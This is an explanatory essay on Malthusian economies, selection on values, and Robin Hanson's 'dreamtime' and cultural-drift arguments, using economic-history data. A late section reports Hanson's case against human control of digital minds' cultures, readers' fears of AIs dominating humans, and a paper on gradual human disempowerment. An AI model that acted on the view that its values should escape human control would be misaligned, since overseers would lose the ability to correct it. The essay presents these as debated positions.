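# Rapid Economic Growth as a Release from Malthusian Selection Pressure on Values

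## Malthusian economies, selection and slack

According to the standard account in economics, ordinary people for most of history earned just enough to raise enough children to replace themselves. Tools and crops improved, but population grew along with the food supply, so the typical person ended up no richer. Since about 1800, output in the industrial countries has grown much faster than population, and incomes there have risen many times over.

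The economist Robin Hanson argues that this run of fast growth has loosened a constraint on what people can value. Among people with nothing to spare, beliefs and habits that leave their holders with fewer children or followers tend to die out. Among the rich, the same beliefs can last, at least for a while, which is why Hanson calls the present era a "dreamtime." His claim combines two older ideas, Thomas Malthus's theory of population and Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection. Reading Malthus helped Darwin arrive at his theory, but the two theories are separate, and the distinction matters here.

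### How a Malthusian economy works

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark builds the model from three assumptions: birth rates rise with living standards, death rates fall as living standards rise, and living standards fall as population rises.

The assumption about population and living standards depends on one factor of production being fixed, which before 1800 was land. Clark gives the example of a peasant with fifty acres. Working alone, he does best to let cattle or sheep fend for themselves. With a helper he can also keep milk cows, with several more he can plough for grain, and with many he can grow vegetables and hoe the weeds by hand. Under the law of diminishing returns, each extra worker raises total output by less than the one before, so output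 per person falls.

In a worked example from *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, part of CORE Econ's online textbook, 1,500 farmers work a fixed area of land. Each produces 500 kg of grain, exactly the subsistence level, so their number holds steady. Then a better plough raises output to 600 kg each. The farmers are better off, so they have more children, fewer of them die, and the population grows. But each additional farmer leaves less land per head, so average output falls. The population stops growing at 2,100 farmers, when each is back to producing 500 kg and eats no better than before the plough. Total output has risen 40%, from 750 to 1,050 tonnes, and so has the number of farmers.

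The subsistence level is the income at which a population just replaces itself, which need not mean hunger. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, so by definition incomes were at subsistence in both periods. Yet Clark estimates that an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept a man fit to work. The subsistence level depends on birth and death rates at each level of income, not on technology. In a Malthusian world, war and poor hygiene therefore left the survivors materially richer in the long run by raising the death rate, while peace and good hygiene left people poorer.

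Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, get the result in a few lines of algebra. Output is

Y = (AX)^α · L^(1−α)

where X is land, A the level of technology, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by L gives output per worker, y = (AX/L)^α, which falls as L rises. Parents spend a fraction γ of their income on children, and a child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has n = γy/ρ surviving children. (The model gives every child a single parent.) Population stands still when n = 1, and that happens at y = ρ/γ. Technology has dropped out. If a child costs 100 kg of grain and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, income settles at 500 kg however good the plough is. What A does determine is the number of people, which in the long run rises in proportion to it.

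Ashraf and Galor note that this conclusion requires only that population growth responds to income and that labour has diminishing returns because some input is fixed. The response to income now looks quite different in many rich countries, where people with higher incomes tend to have fewer children.

### Output against population

Income per person is output divided by population, so its growth rate is the growth rate of output minus that of population. This is exact for continuous rates and a close approximation for small annual ones.

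Suppose 100 people share 50,000 kg of grain, or 500 kg each. Output grows at 3% a year and population at 1%, so income per person grows at about 2%. After 35 years, output is roughly 140,700 kg and population is about 142, so income per person has nearly doubled to just over 990 kg. If population had also grown at 3%, total output would have been the same, but everyone would still have 500 kg. We therefore can't tell from a high rate of economic growth alone whether people are getting richer.

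A single invention raises income only until population catches up. *Before Growth* (Whelan, 2021), a set of lecture notes on the Malthusian model, contrasts this with modern growth, where population can keep rising without lowering income if technology improves fast enough in every period. Birth rates also limit how fast human populations can grow. The highest that Clark cites are 50 to 60 per thousand people a year, so even if nobody died, natural increase could not add much more than 6% a year.

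### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differential propagation: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

While these conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. Lewontin required reproductive success itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that it is enough for a trait linked to reproductive success to be heritable. If tall people have more children this generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Parent and offspring need only resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

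None of this requires genes, and Lewontin said explicitly that cultural inheritance would suffice. A child might get a value such as thrift partly from a cautious temperament, which genes influence, and partly from parents who praise saving, and might also learn it from a teacher or friends. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers on culture call learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from other members of the parents' generation oblique transmission, and learning from peers horizontal transmission. Software can also be copied directly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) lists several other ways one version of an AI system can come to resemble the last: developers customise an existing system, AI agents design similar successors, or agents imitate the behaviour of earlier ones.

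The strength of selection has a simple measure. Let one group have size P and grow at rate a, and let another have size Q and grow at rate b. If both grow exponentially and neither affects the other, then after t years

ln(P/Q) = ln(P₀/Q₀) + (a − b)t

where P₀ and Q₀ are the starting sizes. The logarithm of the ratio changes each year by the difference between the growth rates. Cancer researchers use the same equation in *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* to predict which of two cell lines will take over a culture, and it works just as well for religions or firms so long as its assumptions hold. With a gap of 1 percentage point, the ratio doubles when 0.01 × t reaches ln 2, or 0.693, which takes about 70 years. A group that starts as 1% of the population and keeps that advantage makes up half of it after some 460 years. With a gap of 10 points it needs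 46.

How fast organisms reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, so every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but one type splits faster. If the fast type splits daily and the slow type every other day, then after ten days a fast founder has 1,024 descendants and a slow one has 32.

Overall growth cancels out of the formula. Groups growing at 2% and 1% diverge as fast as groups growing at 11% and 10%, or as one group growing at 0.5% and another shrinking at 0.5%. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, complains that biologists often report the ratio of the growth rates instead of the difference, which hides this. This is a problem for a simple reading of Hanson's thesis, because selection can continue even when resources are plentiful. Lewontin's example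 was two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat, which still undergo selection if one divides faster. Growth relieves the pressure on a value only if it narrows the gap in growth rates between the people who hold the value and the people who do not.

Scarcity does not reliably widen that gap either. Chevin simulated two strains that multiply by 1.08 and 1.09 per generation when they have room. In one run, both strains could sustain the same maximum population, and the faster strain's advantage fell to zero as the space filled up. In another, the faster strain could also sustain a larger population on the same resources, and its advantage stayed constant. So the effect of crowding depends on whether the trait helps in a crowded population. A taste for large families might be an advantage on an empty frontier but not once the land is full, while thrift might help only once the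 land is full.

Selection can also change the subsistence level. Whelan notes that couples in Britain before the Industrial Revolution tended to marry late because they were saving to support a family, which kept births down. Fewer births keep incomes up in a Malthusian economy. If some families drop the custom and their children do the same, they have more children than the rest and become a larger share of the population. As the population grows, everyone's income falls. A custom that keeps a whole population comfortable can disappear this way unless law, religion or social pressure makes everyone follow it.

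### Adaptive values, good values and values in practice

A trait is adaptive if it tends to raise the number of its holder's successors, and maladaptive if it tends to lower it. Successors may be biological, meaning descendants, or cultural, meaning people who take up the trait from its holder. A trait can spread culturally even if it reduces the number of its holders' descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses one example, the spread of small families in Italy. The researchers Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman explained it by women learning the practice from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, the daughters of large families would have outnumbered the rest and kept large families common.

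An adaptive trait is one that tends to become more common, whether or not it is good. Hendrycks gives Nazism as an example of an ideology that was very good at spreading and drove its believers to terrible crimes, and millions of Germans died in the war it brought about. Many values that most people admire, such as honesty towards customers, may well be adaptive too.

Selection changes how common a value is only if the value affects what people do and what they do affects how many successors they have. Two tenant farmers at subsistence, one who loves music and one who doesn't, will behave alike if both must spend every daylight hour in the fields to feed their children. They will leave about as many children, so selection won't change how common the love of music is. Poverty can therefore protect a value that would otherwise reduce its holders' number of successors, by keeping them from acting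 on it. If both farmers had spare income, the music lover might spend his on a fiddle while his neighbour spent his on another child, and selection may then start to work against the love of music.

### Slack and digital minds

Slack means resources beyond what survival and replacement require, which their owner can spend on other ends. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes a Malthusian economy in which land was the bottleneck and workers earned just enough to live on. In his account, industrialisation then made labour the scarce factor, and average returns to labour in advanced countries rose to about 20 times subsistence needs. At that ratio, roughly 95% of the average worker's income is slack. The average hides how unevenly slack is distributed. Malthusian societies had slack too, but much of it went to landowners, who lived on rent, the income from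 owning something scarce.

People with slack can spend it on art, pets or causes that bring them no successors, and while everyone has plenty, nobody is ruined by doing so. But some people may use theirs to have more children or win converts. If those children and converts do the same, the relative-growth formula applies to them as it would in a famine. Slack lets a maladaptive value survive longer but does not stop its share from shrinking.

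A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and can be copied. It might be an AI system or an emulation, which is made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. A digital mind's subsistence level is the cost of the hardware and energy that run it. Companies and users may decide which digital minds multiply, but the theory still applies, since Godfrey-Smith observes that biology draws no important line between natural and artificial selection. People need years to raise a child, whereas the number of digital minds can grow as fast as someone can supply computers to run them, so it might keep pace with even a very fast-growing economy. A copy also starts out with the same values as the original, so a small difference in how often people copy different minds could change the mix of values within months instead of centuries.

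## Hanson's dreamtime argument and how he revised it

In *This is the Dream Time*, a short essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2009) compared the present with the long past when all humans were foragers and with a distant future when their descendants have spread through space. He took the name from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which the events of the dreamtime established the values and laws that people live by. The name fits his argument because he thinks the present is full of illusions and will shape what comes after.

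### Foragers, moderns and distant descendants

Foragers lived near subsistence in small groups and rarely met anyone from a distant culture. They held many false beliefs, but in Hanson's account these seldom did them much harm, and their behaviour was usually adaptive. He expects our distant descendants to resemble them in several ways. Discovery and growth will be slow because people will already know almost everything worth knowing. Distance will split them into many separate cultures, most of them will live near subsistence, and their behaviour will again be adaptive. The present differs from both periods in its fast growth, its single connected world economy and, above all, how far people act on false beliefs and on values that leave them with fewer successors.

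Hanson's prediction about subsistence depends on whether output or population grows faster. Output is growing faster now, but Hanson thinks physical limits will prevent this from continuing for a million years. He accepts that richer nations now have fewer children, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, a communal Protestant sect, have many. He expects such groups to eventually outgrow the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it." A low average birth rate therefore doesn't undermine his prediction as long as one such group keeps a higher birth rate.

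An early reader of the essay doubted that everyone would be free to have as many children as they liked. The reader argued that rulers restrict reproduction where it causes them trouble, so some regions will probably be crowded and poor, while in others people will feel no urge to have children or someone will limit how many they have.

Hanson took up this kind of objection in his 2016 book about a society of emulations. He argued that uneven limits on reproduction favour whoever is best at evading them. If governments hand out permission to reproduce according to political power, they favour people who are good at getting and keeping power. He thinks only forceful worldwide control would stop selection, and he doubts that anyone could organise it soon. This argument works well against rules that people can evade, but less well against the patchwork if each region can defend its borders and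 keep the crowded ones from expanding. Hanson himself mentions many immovable local governments with similar rules as one way the future might avoid subsistence.

He also wrote in 2009 that these distant descendants would be "basically happy," but he gave no reason. In the book, he gives one for emulations. Because of competition, most would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, who love their jobs. They would live in virtual worlds without intense hunger, illness or pain, but they would work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. Their happiness would come partly from selection, since people who hated such a life would leave few copies.

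### Why the present is prone to delusion

Hanson uses "delusions" for both wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values, but the two are different. A false belief can be adaptive, as he thinks many foragers' beliefs were, and a value such as the love of solitude is neither true nor false.

The cause he lists that relates most closely to economic growth is that wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. A poor farmer who plants by the wrong omens may lose his children to hunger, while an office worker with equally odd beliefs about the stars still collects her salary. Another cause is that knowledge has grown so quickly, and changed so much, that many people think anything is possible and hesitate to call any belief a delusion.

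Other causes come from evolutionary psychology. People do many things to show off their loyalty or ability while believing they have another reason. In Hanson's example, we pay for doctors to show that we care about our relatives, but believe we do it to make them well. He thinks humans evolved to do more of this in good times, which by forager standards include the whole modern era. Little that a forager could build would last until the next famine, but allies and a good reputation might, so it made sense to devote times of plenty to charity, morals and leisure.

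Hanson also distinguishes concrete thinking, which people use for practical matters close at hand, from abstract thinking, which he believes evolved more for making a good impression. Modern life involves distant people and large institutions, so it calls for more abstract thought, which he thinks allows errors that look good. Foragers occasionally enjoyed music and stories in the safety of the campfire, but professionals now produce much stronger versions, which he calls super-stimuli, that fill a large part of the day. Professional writers and speakers can also persuade through eloquence and repetition, because their audiences evolved to respond to these as well as to logic.

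Only the cushion of wealth depends directly on output growing faster than population. A poor country with television, advertising and rapid social change would have most of the other causes. The cushion explains why delusions last, while the other causes mostly explain how they arise. If incomes fell back to subsistence, delusions would fade only if they harmed people enough that those people gave them up or left fewer successors.

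Low fertility is the best of Hanson's examples, because people in rich countries could raise many more children than they do. In the book he grants some evidence that smaller families led to more grandchildren early in the shift to low birth rates, but says that today they clearly lead to fewer. Small families are maladaptive only if one counts descendants, though, because as a piece of culture the habit has spread across much of the world.

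Medicine and education are weaker examples. Hanson claims that extra spending on them buys little more health or productivity, which could be true even if vaccines and literacy do a lot of good. Even if he is right, the extra spending lowers the number of someone's successors only if the money would otherwise have gone to raising children or winning converts. Democracy is an even more contestable example. He complains that it favours the fleeting opinions of the median voter over the considered views of experts, and a reader replied that experts have agendas of their own. Their dispute is about good government, and Hanson offers no evidence that democracies leave fewer successors than other states.

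Hanson did not treat this as an emergency in 2009. He imagined descendants setting their legends in our time, including tragedies about people who foresaw "the coming slow stable adaptive eons" and tried in vain to prevent them. But he thought delusions might sway a few decisions with permanent effects, good or bad, on matters such as nuclear weapons, global warming and "rampaging robots."

### The argument in four premises

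The essay is a comparison of eras, but its argument comes down to four premises, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. Past behaviour was mostly adaptive, because people near subsistence could not afford costly errors. Economic history can show how close to subsistence people lived, and anthropology can show how well their customs served them.
2. Fast growth loosened this constraint. Data on births, deaths and conversions in rich populations can show how strongly people's values still affect their number of successors.
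3. Income per person cannot rise forever, because either output will stop growing or population will overtake it. Growth models, physics and demography bear on this.
4. Once slack is gone, selection removes maladaptive values. Theories of competition bear on this, as do experiments in which competing agents multiply or die out.

Hanson's premise that past customs were mostly adaptive is open to doubt. People learn most of what they know by copying others and cannot test every custom, so harmful customs can spread along with useful ones, even among the very poor. If foragers and peasants had many harmful customs, the present is less exceptional than Hanson thinks.

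Selection through hunger, disease and conquest has clearly weakened, but selection can continue even when growth has brought plenty. Hanson's own example of the Hutterites implies strong selection on fertility in the middle of the dreamtime.

When growth in income per person ends depends on what ends it. Physical limits might be many thousands of years away, but a population of digital minds could outgrow output within years, even as output grew faster than ever before. A return to subsistence might also change what people do without changing what they want, as with the farmer too poor to act on his love of music.

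### Speed, safety and status

In the 2016 book Hanson kept the comparison of eras but put more weight on the speed of change. He argued that farming changed people's surroundings faster than genes could adapt, and that industry now changes them faster than culture can. Such a lag would make behaviour maladaptive even if nobody had any slack. He also called whole cultures maladaptive, arguing that they do less than they could to spread through war, trade, teaching and conversion.

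In the book, Hanson also expected the dreamtime to end much sooner than he had before. He guessed that emulations might arrive within about a century. The economy might then double every month, but he expected the number of emulations to grow so fast that most would earn close to subsistence, so fast growth would end the dreamtime instead of prolonging it.

Hanson warned readers that their descendants would probably seem as strange to them as they would seem to their ancestors. A reviewer at Econlib disagrees, seeing "a largely constant human nature" and finding Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome at least as credible as modern ones. If the reviewer is right, growth has changed people less than Hanson believes. But a reader can understand a Roman's motives and still be appalled by his views on slavery, so Hanson and the reviewer could both be partly right.

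*Dreamtime Social Games* (Hanson, 2019), written ten years after the original essay, describes how safety changes what people admire. Groups give status to hunters during famine and to warriors during war. Groups that have long felt safe care more about beauty, wit, taste and who likes whom. Hanson finds this pattern at Versailles, in the Japanese court of *The Tale of Genji* and at Google. He also mentions firms that tried prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a project will finish on time. The firms hoped to find their best-informed people, but the winners tended to be awkward contrarians whom managers did not want to promote.

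This mechanism doesn't depend on births or deaths. The same people admire different things when they feel safe, and Hanson notes that wars often return them to their earlier values for a time. If much of what distinguishes modern values is a response to comfort, poverty could reverse it within a lifetime, long before selection had any effect.

Two years later, in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* (Hanson, 2021), he proposed that humans evolved to judge their rank in society by their absolute wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, large differences in average wealth between societies didn't last long, so people with plenty usually did rank high. Growth has since made plenty common in rich countries, and almost everyone there feels like an aristocrat. Hanson uses this to explain why modern people are less violent, stay in school longer, talk more about politics and have fewer children. On his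 account, they delay having children to compete for a high position that in the past would have let them raise many.

The theory accounts for many trends, but Hanson already knew those trends when he fitted it to them, and parts of it are doubtful. He says that medicine, nutrition and clean water poorly explain the long fall in death rates, and credits much of it to lower stress among people who feel important. This is a large claim, and he offers no measurements to support it. A reader suggested a simpler explanation for the fall in violence, which is that people have more reason to fight over property when losing it could mean starving. Hanson himself raised another difficulty in 2023. If people delay having children until they reach the top, those who get there should have large families. He suggested that modern people never receive the signal that would trigger this, such as having others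 around them obey their orders.

### How slack became a danger

In September 2024, nearly fifteen years after the essay, Hanson looked back at what he had missed. He had noticed that cultures had become less varied and that selection on them had weakened. But delusions had distracted him, and he had overlooked how much faster cultures now change from within. Because he was comparing whole eras, he also hadn't asked how things might get worse during the dreamtime, or how painful it might be to bring selection back.

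By then he was calling the problem cultural drift. Hanson's *My Culture Posts* (2025), a dated list of his writing on the subject, has two entries from 2018, a third from October 2023 and more than forty from 2024. The main essay appeared in the magazine Quillette in April 2024. Discussing it in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson began by saying that old people notice that even a culture's deepest values can change within one lifetime.

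The argument starts from an analogy with biology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a listener's outline of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, begins with the claim that selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. Habits that one person or firm can easily change, such as a company's accounting method, still evolve well. But a couple can't change the age at which everyone they know expects to marry, and norms like that improve mainly when cultures with better ones replace cultures with worse ones.

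Hanson (2025), in *Our Big Oops*, compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver stays on the road only if the car's speed, the bends and the delay in steering all stay within limits. Similarly, he says, culture needs enough variety and selection for the rate at which it and its environment change. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change and often struck by war, famine and disease. When one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into something close to a single culture among the world's elites. People now treat activists who change norms as heroes, and cultures rarely die. The main selection pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to work.

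A made-up example shows why this is worse than the situation he described in 2009. Suppose a norm moves one step in a random direction each generation, and a society can survive a norm up to five steps from where it began. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of moves, so it reaches five steps after 25 generations. If the norm moves three steps at a time, it takes only three generations. Wealth might double the distance a society can survive to ten steps, but with three-step moves the norm will typically pass that within twelve generations. Wealth gives the society more time but does not bring the norm back. In the peasant world, neighbours replaced any society that had strayed too far, which kept the surviving norms close to what worked.

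Hanson suggests that some drift is a return to forager habits that farming societies had suppressed, rather than random change: more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and less religion, self-control and fertility. He expects world population to fall within decades and innovation to stall. He projects that small religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and the Haredim, will take over within a few centuries, grow rich and start drifting themselves.

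A reader of the blog was more optimistic about the same changes, suggesting that the new norms may be reasonable adjustments that have perhaps gone too far. People who grow richer can sensibly spend more on pleasure, and people with contraception can sensibly worry less about chastity. This explanation fits many of Hanson's examples, but it fits very low fertility less well if the population keeps shrinking as a result.

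Hanson's tone changed a great deal between 2009 and October 2024, when he wrote, in a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reprints, that he felt "betrayed and adrift" and could no longer stay loyal to his culture's norms. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he also criticizes the intellectual world he has loved all his life, where clever young people discuss big issues in the abstract and then influence policy. He now thinks this world contributes to the decline.

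Hanson also dislikes most of the remedies. Splitting the world into isolated groups would restore variety but slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be terrible. He likes futarchy, a form of government in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach an agreed goal, but thinks it is unlikely to succeed. In October 2026 he was still looking for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation."

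One objection is that people may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, along with whatever else their members hoped to achieve. This is a reason to be adaptive enough to survive, but not to be as adaptive as possible. One reader asked whether people could allow themselves a limited amount of drift, and Hanson answered that nobody knows how to stay "just a bit maladaptive."

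### Digital minds as a cure

Digital minds might supply the missing selection. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Hanson, 2024), posted that July, considers each part of the problem. Selection would probably be much stronger, because people could create digital minds faster than the economy grows if regulation allowed it, and wages would then fall to subsistence. Variety could rise or fall, since cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture while the upheaval of the transition might create new ones. Hanson saw no reason why their cultures would naturally change from within more or less than ours. He listed disease among the selection pressures, and a reader reasonably asked why minds in a virtual world would suffer it at all.

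On 12 August 2024, by the dates in *My Culture Posts*, Hanson went further and argued against enslaving digital minds. By slavery he meant stopping them from developing their own cultures; he did not count working for subsistence pay. He pointed out that parents teach their children but cannot dictate their adult values, and that any ancestor's influence fades over the generations. Since most people accept this, he asked why they should demand permanent control over digital descendants. He concluded that we should be "eager, not reluctant" to see Malthusian worlds of digital minds, because competition there would get cultural evolution working again.

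Many of his readers were more worried about what would happen to humans. They asked why digital minds would leave humans any resources if those minds dominated the world and wanted the same resources. Hanson replied that farmers did not exterminate all foragers and that industry has not exterminated traditional farmers. A reader countered that foragers survived mostly in places farmers could not reach or did not want, which makes the precedent much less comforting. Hanson also said that humans would start out owning most of the capital and could live on it for a long time if they didn't lose it.

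In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think that people would lose it. They argue that economies and states have served human interests because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to look after people, and companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence the law. Property depends on law, so owning capital is only as safe as the institutions that protect it. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement, but it bears directly on the condition in Hanson's reply.

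Hanson hopes that the first digital minds will inherit love, humour and a respect for law from the people who make them. Drawing on Hanson's own theory, one reader asked what would be left of these traits after ten generations of hard selection if minds without them did better. Another reader doubted the comparison between digital minds and children, since human descendants can stray only as far as human psychology allows. This reader imagined an AI that cares only about cleaning houses. A Stone Age hunter who saw the modern world would still recognise families and love in it, but he would find nothing he cared about in a future of spotless empty houses. Hanson answered that the range of human values is already "plenty terrifying".

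Others questioned whether life at subsistence in a well-adapted culture would be better than life with plenty in a drifting one, and whether digital minds would be conscious. Hanson's argument does not settle either question, because it shows at most that such a world might last.

Hanson became slightly more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, an undated post that was online by July 2026. He observed that people resist letting markets run more of human life but seem more willing to let markets run the world of AIs, and that capitalism might then make AI cultures adaptive. He thought this could fail if people loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture by law.

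Readers asked what the AIs would be adapting to. A culture can succeed by spreading or by helping its human members have children, while an AI can succeed by making money for its owner, who then runs more copies. These are different kinds of success, and one reader pointed out that richer, more market-driven countries already tend to have fewer births. An AI that customers like and that costs little to run could spread to millions of machines without having any culture of its own. Markets might therefore select very strongly among AIs without helping to repair the human norms that worried Hanson.

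## The historical record of subsistence and the escape from it

Hanson's first premise is that people before the industrial era lived close to subsistence, and that this kept their behaviour adaptive. Economic historians have tested the claim about subsistence with data on population, wages and income. The claim about adaptive behaviour is harder to test, because few old records link what people valued to how many children they left.

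### Technology, population and income before 1500

Ashraf and Galor tested their model's prediction that better technology increases population but not income per person. They compared countries, defined by their modern borders, in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and estimates of income per person by Angus Maddison.

Ashraf and Galor measured technology by the time since most people in each territory had taken up farming, because early farmers had a long head start in developing other skills. But some hidden advantage might explain both early farming and a large population later. They therefore also used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. They assumed that these species affected population thousands of years later only by leading people to farm earlier.

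Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500. The method based on wild species, which covered 96 countries, gave an estimate of 2.1%. Income figures exist for only 31 countries. Among these, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher population density and 0.04% higher income per person. Neither effect on income differed reliably from zero.

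With so few countries, the first income effect could be as large as about 0.4% within the margin of error, still well below the effect on population. Maddison also had little evidence to work from, and if he assumed that early peoples were all about equally poor, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor repeated it with less weight on countries that shared an income figure with others, and the income effects stayed small. But *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015) reports newer estimates in which income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. Technology mostly increased population over thousands of years, but incomes could still change substantially within a few centuries.

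### How closely wages followed population

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) combined the real wages of unskilled English building workers with population estimates for each decade from 1250 to 1860.

We can't tell from wages alone whether productivity was growing, because wages also rise when plague kills workers and leaves more land for each survivor. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly the same as in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300, since the population was about the same size.

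Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348 to estimate how strongly wages depended on population. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. This let them treat any wage change that population did not explain as a change in productivity. Using a fuller version of their model, which adds capital and later plagues, they estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

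They also found that population responded weakly to wages. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have needed 354 years to recover half its loss if people always worked the same number of days a year, or 116 years if working days varied as much as some historians estimate. With constant working days, the data can't rule out that income had no effect on population growth.

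Because population catches up so slowly, steady progress can keep wages high. In the model, the long-run wage w satisfies

ln w = μ/(αγ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land in production and γ is the response of population growth to income. With varying working days, the estimates are about 0.49 for α and 0.09 for γ. Productivity growth of 3% a decade then adds 0.03/(0.49 × 0.09), or about 0.68, to the logarithm of the wage, which nearly doubles the wage itself.

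Long booms are compatible with the Malthusian model. DeLong (2026), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, simulated a Malthusian economy with random plagues and good harvests, and in one run living standards rose for 500 years before crashing. He was responding to Rafael Guthman, whom he quotes as calling the model "plain wrong" because incomes in the Western world rose and fell in three cycles lasting several centuries each. The simulation counters Guthman's objection but also makes the model harder to test, since both long booms and long slumps now fit it.

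The slow response means that many generations of ordinary people had some slack before modern growth began. After the Black Death, English labourers earned well above the long-run level for more than a century. If, as Hanson argues, slack lets maladaptive values spread, they should have begun to spread in fifteenth-century England too, though no surveys of labourers' values exist from that period. However, a weak response in the whole population does not imply weak selection, because selection depends on differences between families.

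### Which families grew

The best evidence on families comes from wills. In *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark counted the surviving children in 2,731 wills that English men left between 1580 and 1640. Fathers were much more likely to leave out daughters than sons, so frequent omissions would have raised the ratio of sons to daughters. But the wills list 1.04 sons per daughter, close to the 1.03 that death rates would predict, so they probably omit few children.

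Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed slightly more than two to replace himself, so the poorest were dying out and many children of the rich were moving down into their places. Clark found a similar pattern among wealthy tenants of the crown as early as 1250.

Selection also requires heredity. Judging by the grandchildren mentioned in the wills, the richest men's children had about 50% more children than the poorest men's children did. If the advantage had been passed on in full, they would have had nearly twice as many. Among 72 pairs of fathers and sons who both left wills, richer fathers tended to have richer sons.

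Clark's *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* concludes that centuries of the rich raising more children favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of people oriented towards economic success. The wills support a narrower claim, because a rich man's son typically ended up with about half his father's fortune, counting his bride's dowry, and that money would have helped him raise a large family whatever he valued. Clark accepts that if men grew rich through luck, or through traits they could not pass on, their larger families would have had no lasting effect on the character of the population.

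The effect of family size on a population's values depends heavily on how faithfully children copied their parents. Suppose thrifty men left 2.9 children and spendthrifts 2.6, and every child copied its father. The ratio of thrifty people to spendthrifts would double in a little over six generations, or about 190 years. If children learned their habits mostly from neighbours and employers, the same difference in family size might have almost no effect.

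Other researchers question which group had the reproductive advantage. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, also counted people who never married or had no children, and found that the middle class did best. Men who left wills in London had only 1.96 surviving children on average, against 2.92 in the countryside. Even so, a hostile review, Economics from the Top Down's *A Review of Gregory Clark's "A Farewell to Alms"* (2019), accepts that the rich had more children than the poor, but rejects Clark's use of this fact to explain the Industrial Revolution.

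In 2002, the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed a theory of selection on how much parents care about their children's skills as opposed to their number. In their model, some parents have fewer children and invest more in each. While most people are poor, these parents end up with more descendants, because skilled children earn more and can afford to raise more children themselves. Parents who value skills become more common, technology improves faster, and incomes start to rise. Once most people can afford children, parents who prefer large families have more descendants instead.

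The model thus predicts that growth reverses the direction of selection on this value rather than ending it. *Human Brain Evolution in a Malthusian Economy* lists similar later models, including ones on selection for entrepreneurial spirit and a future-oriented mindset. These models show that such selection could have worked, but Galor and Moav did not observe the preferences of any medieval parents. Clark's wills fit their theory, but the wills would look the same if wealth mattered and preferences did not.

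### Luxury, migration and conquest

Wu accepts that living standards stagnated for most of history but denies that population growth alone can explain it. He distinguishes subsistence goods such as bread, which do more for population growth, from luxuries such as flowers, circuses and monuments, which do more for enjoyment. In the long run, population growth holds down the amount of bread per person but not the number of flowers, so a better way of growing flowers can permanently give everyone more of them.

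In his algebraic model, long-run living standards are proportional to (B/A)^β, where B is productivity in luxuries, A is productivity in subsistence goods and β is the share of spending that goes to luxuries. If half of spending goes to luxuries, a fourfold rise in B relative to A permanently doubles living standards.

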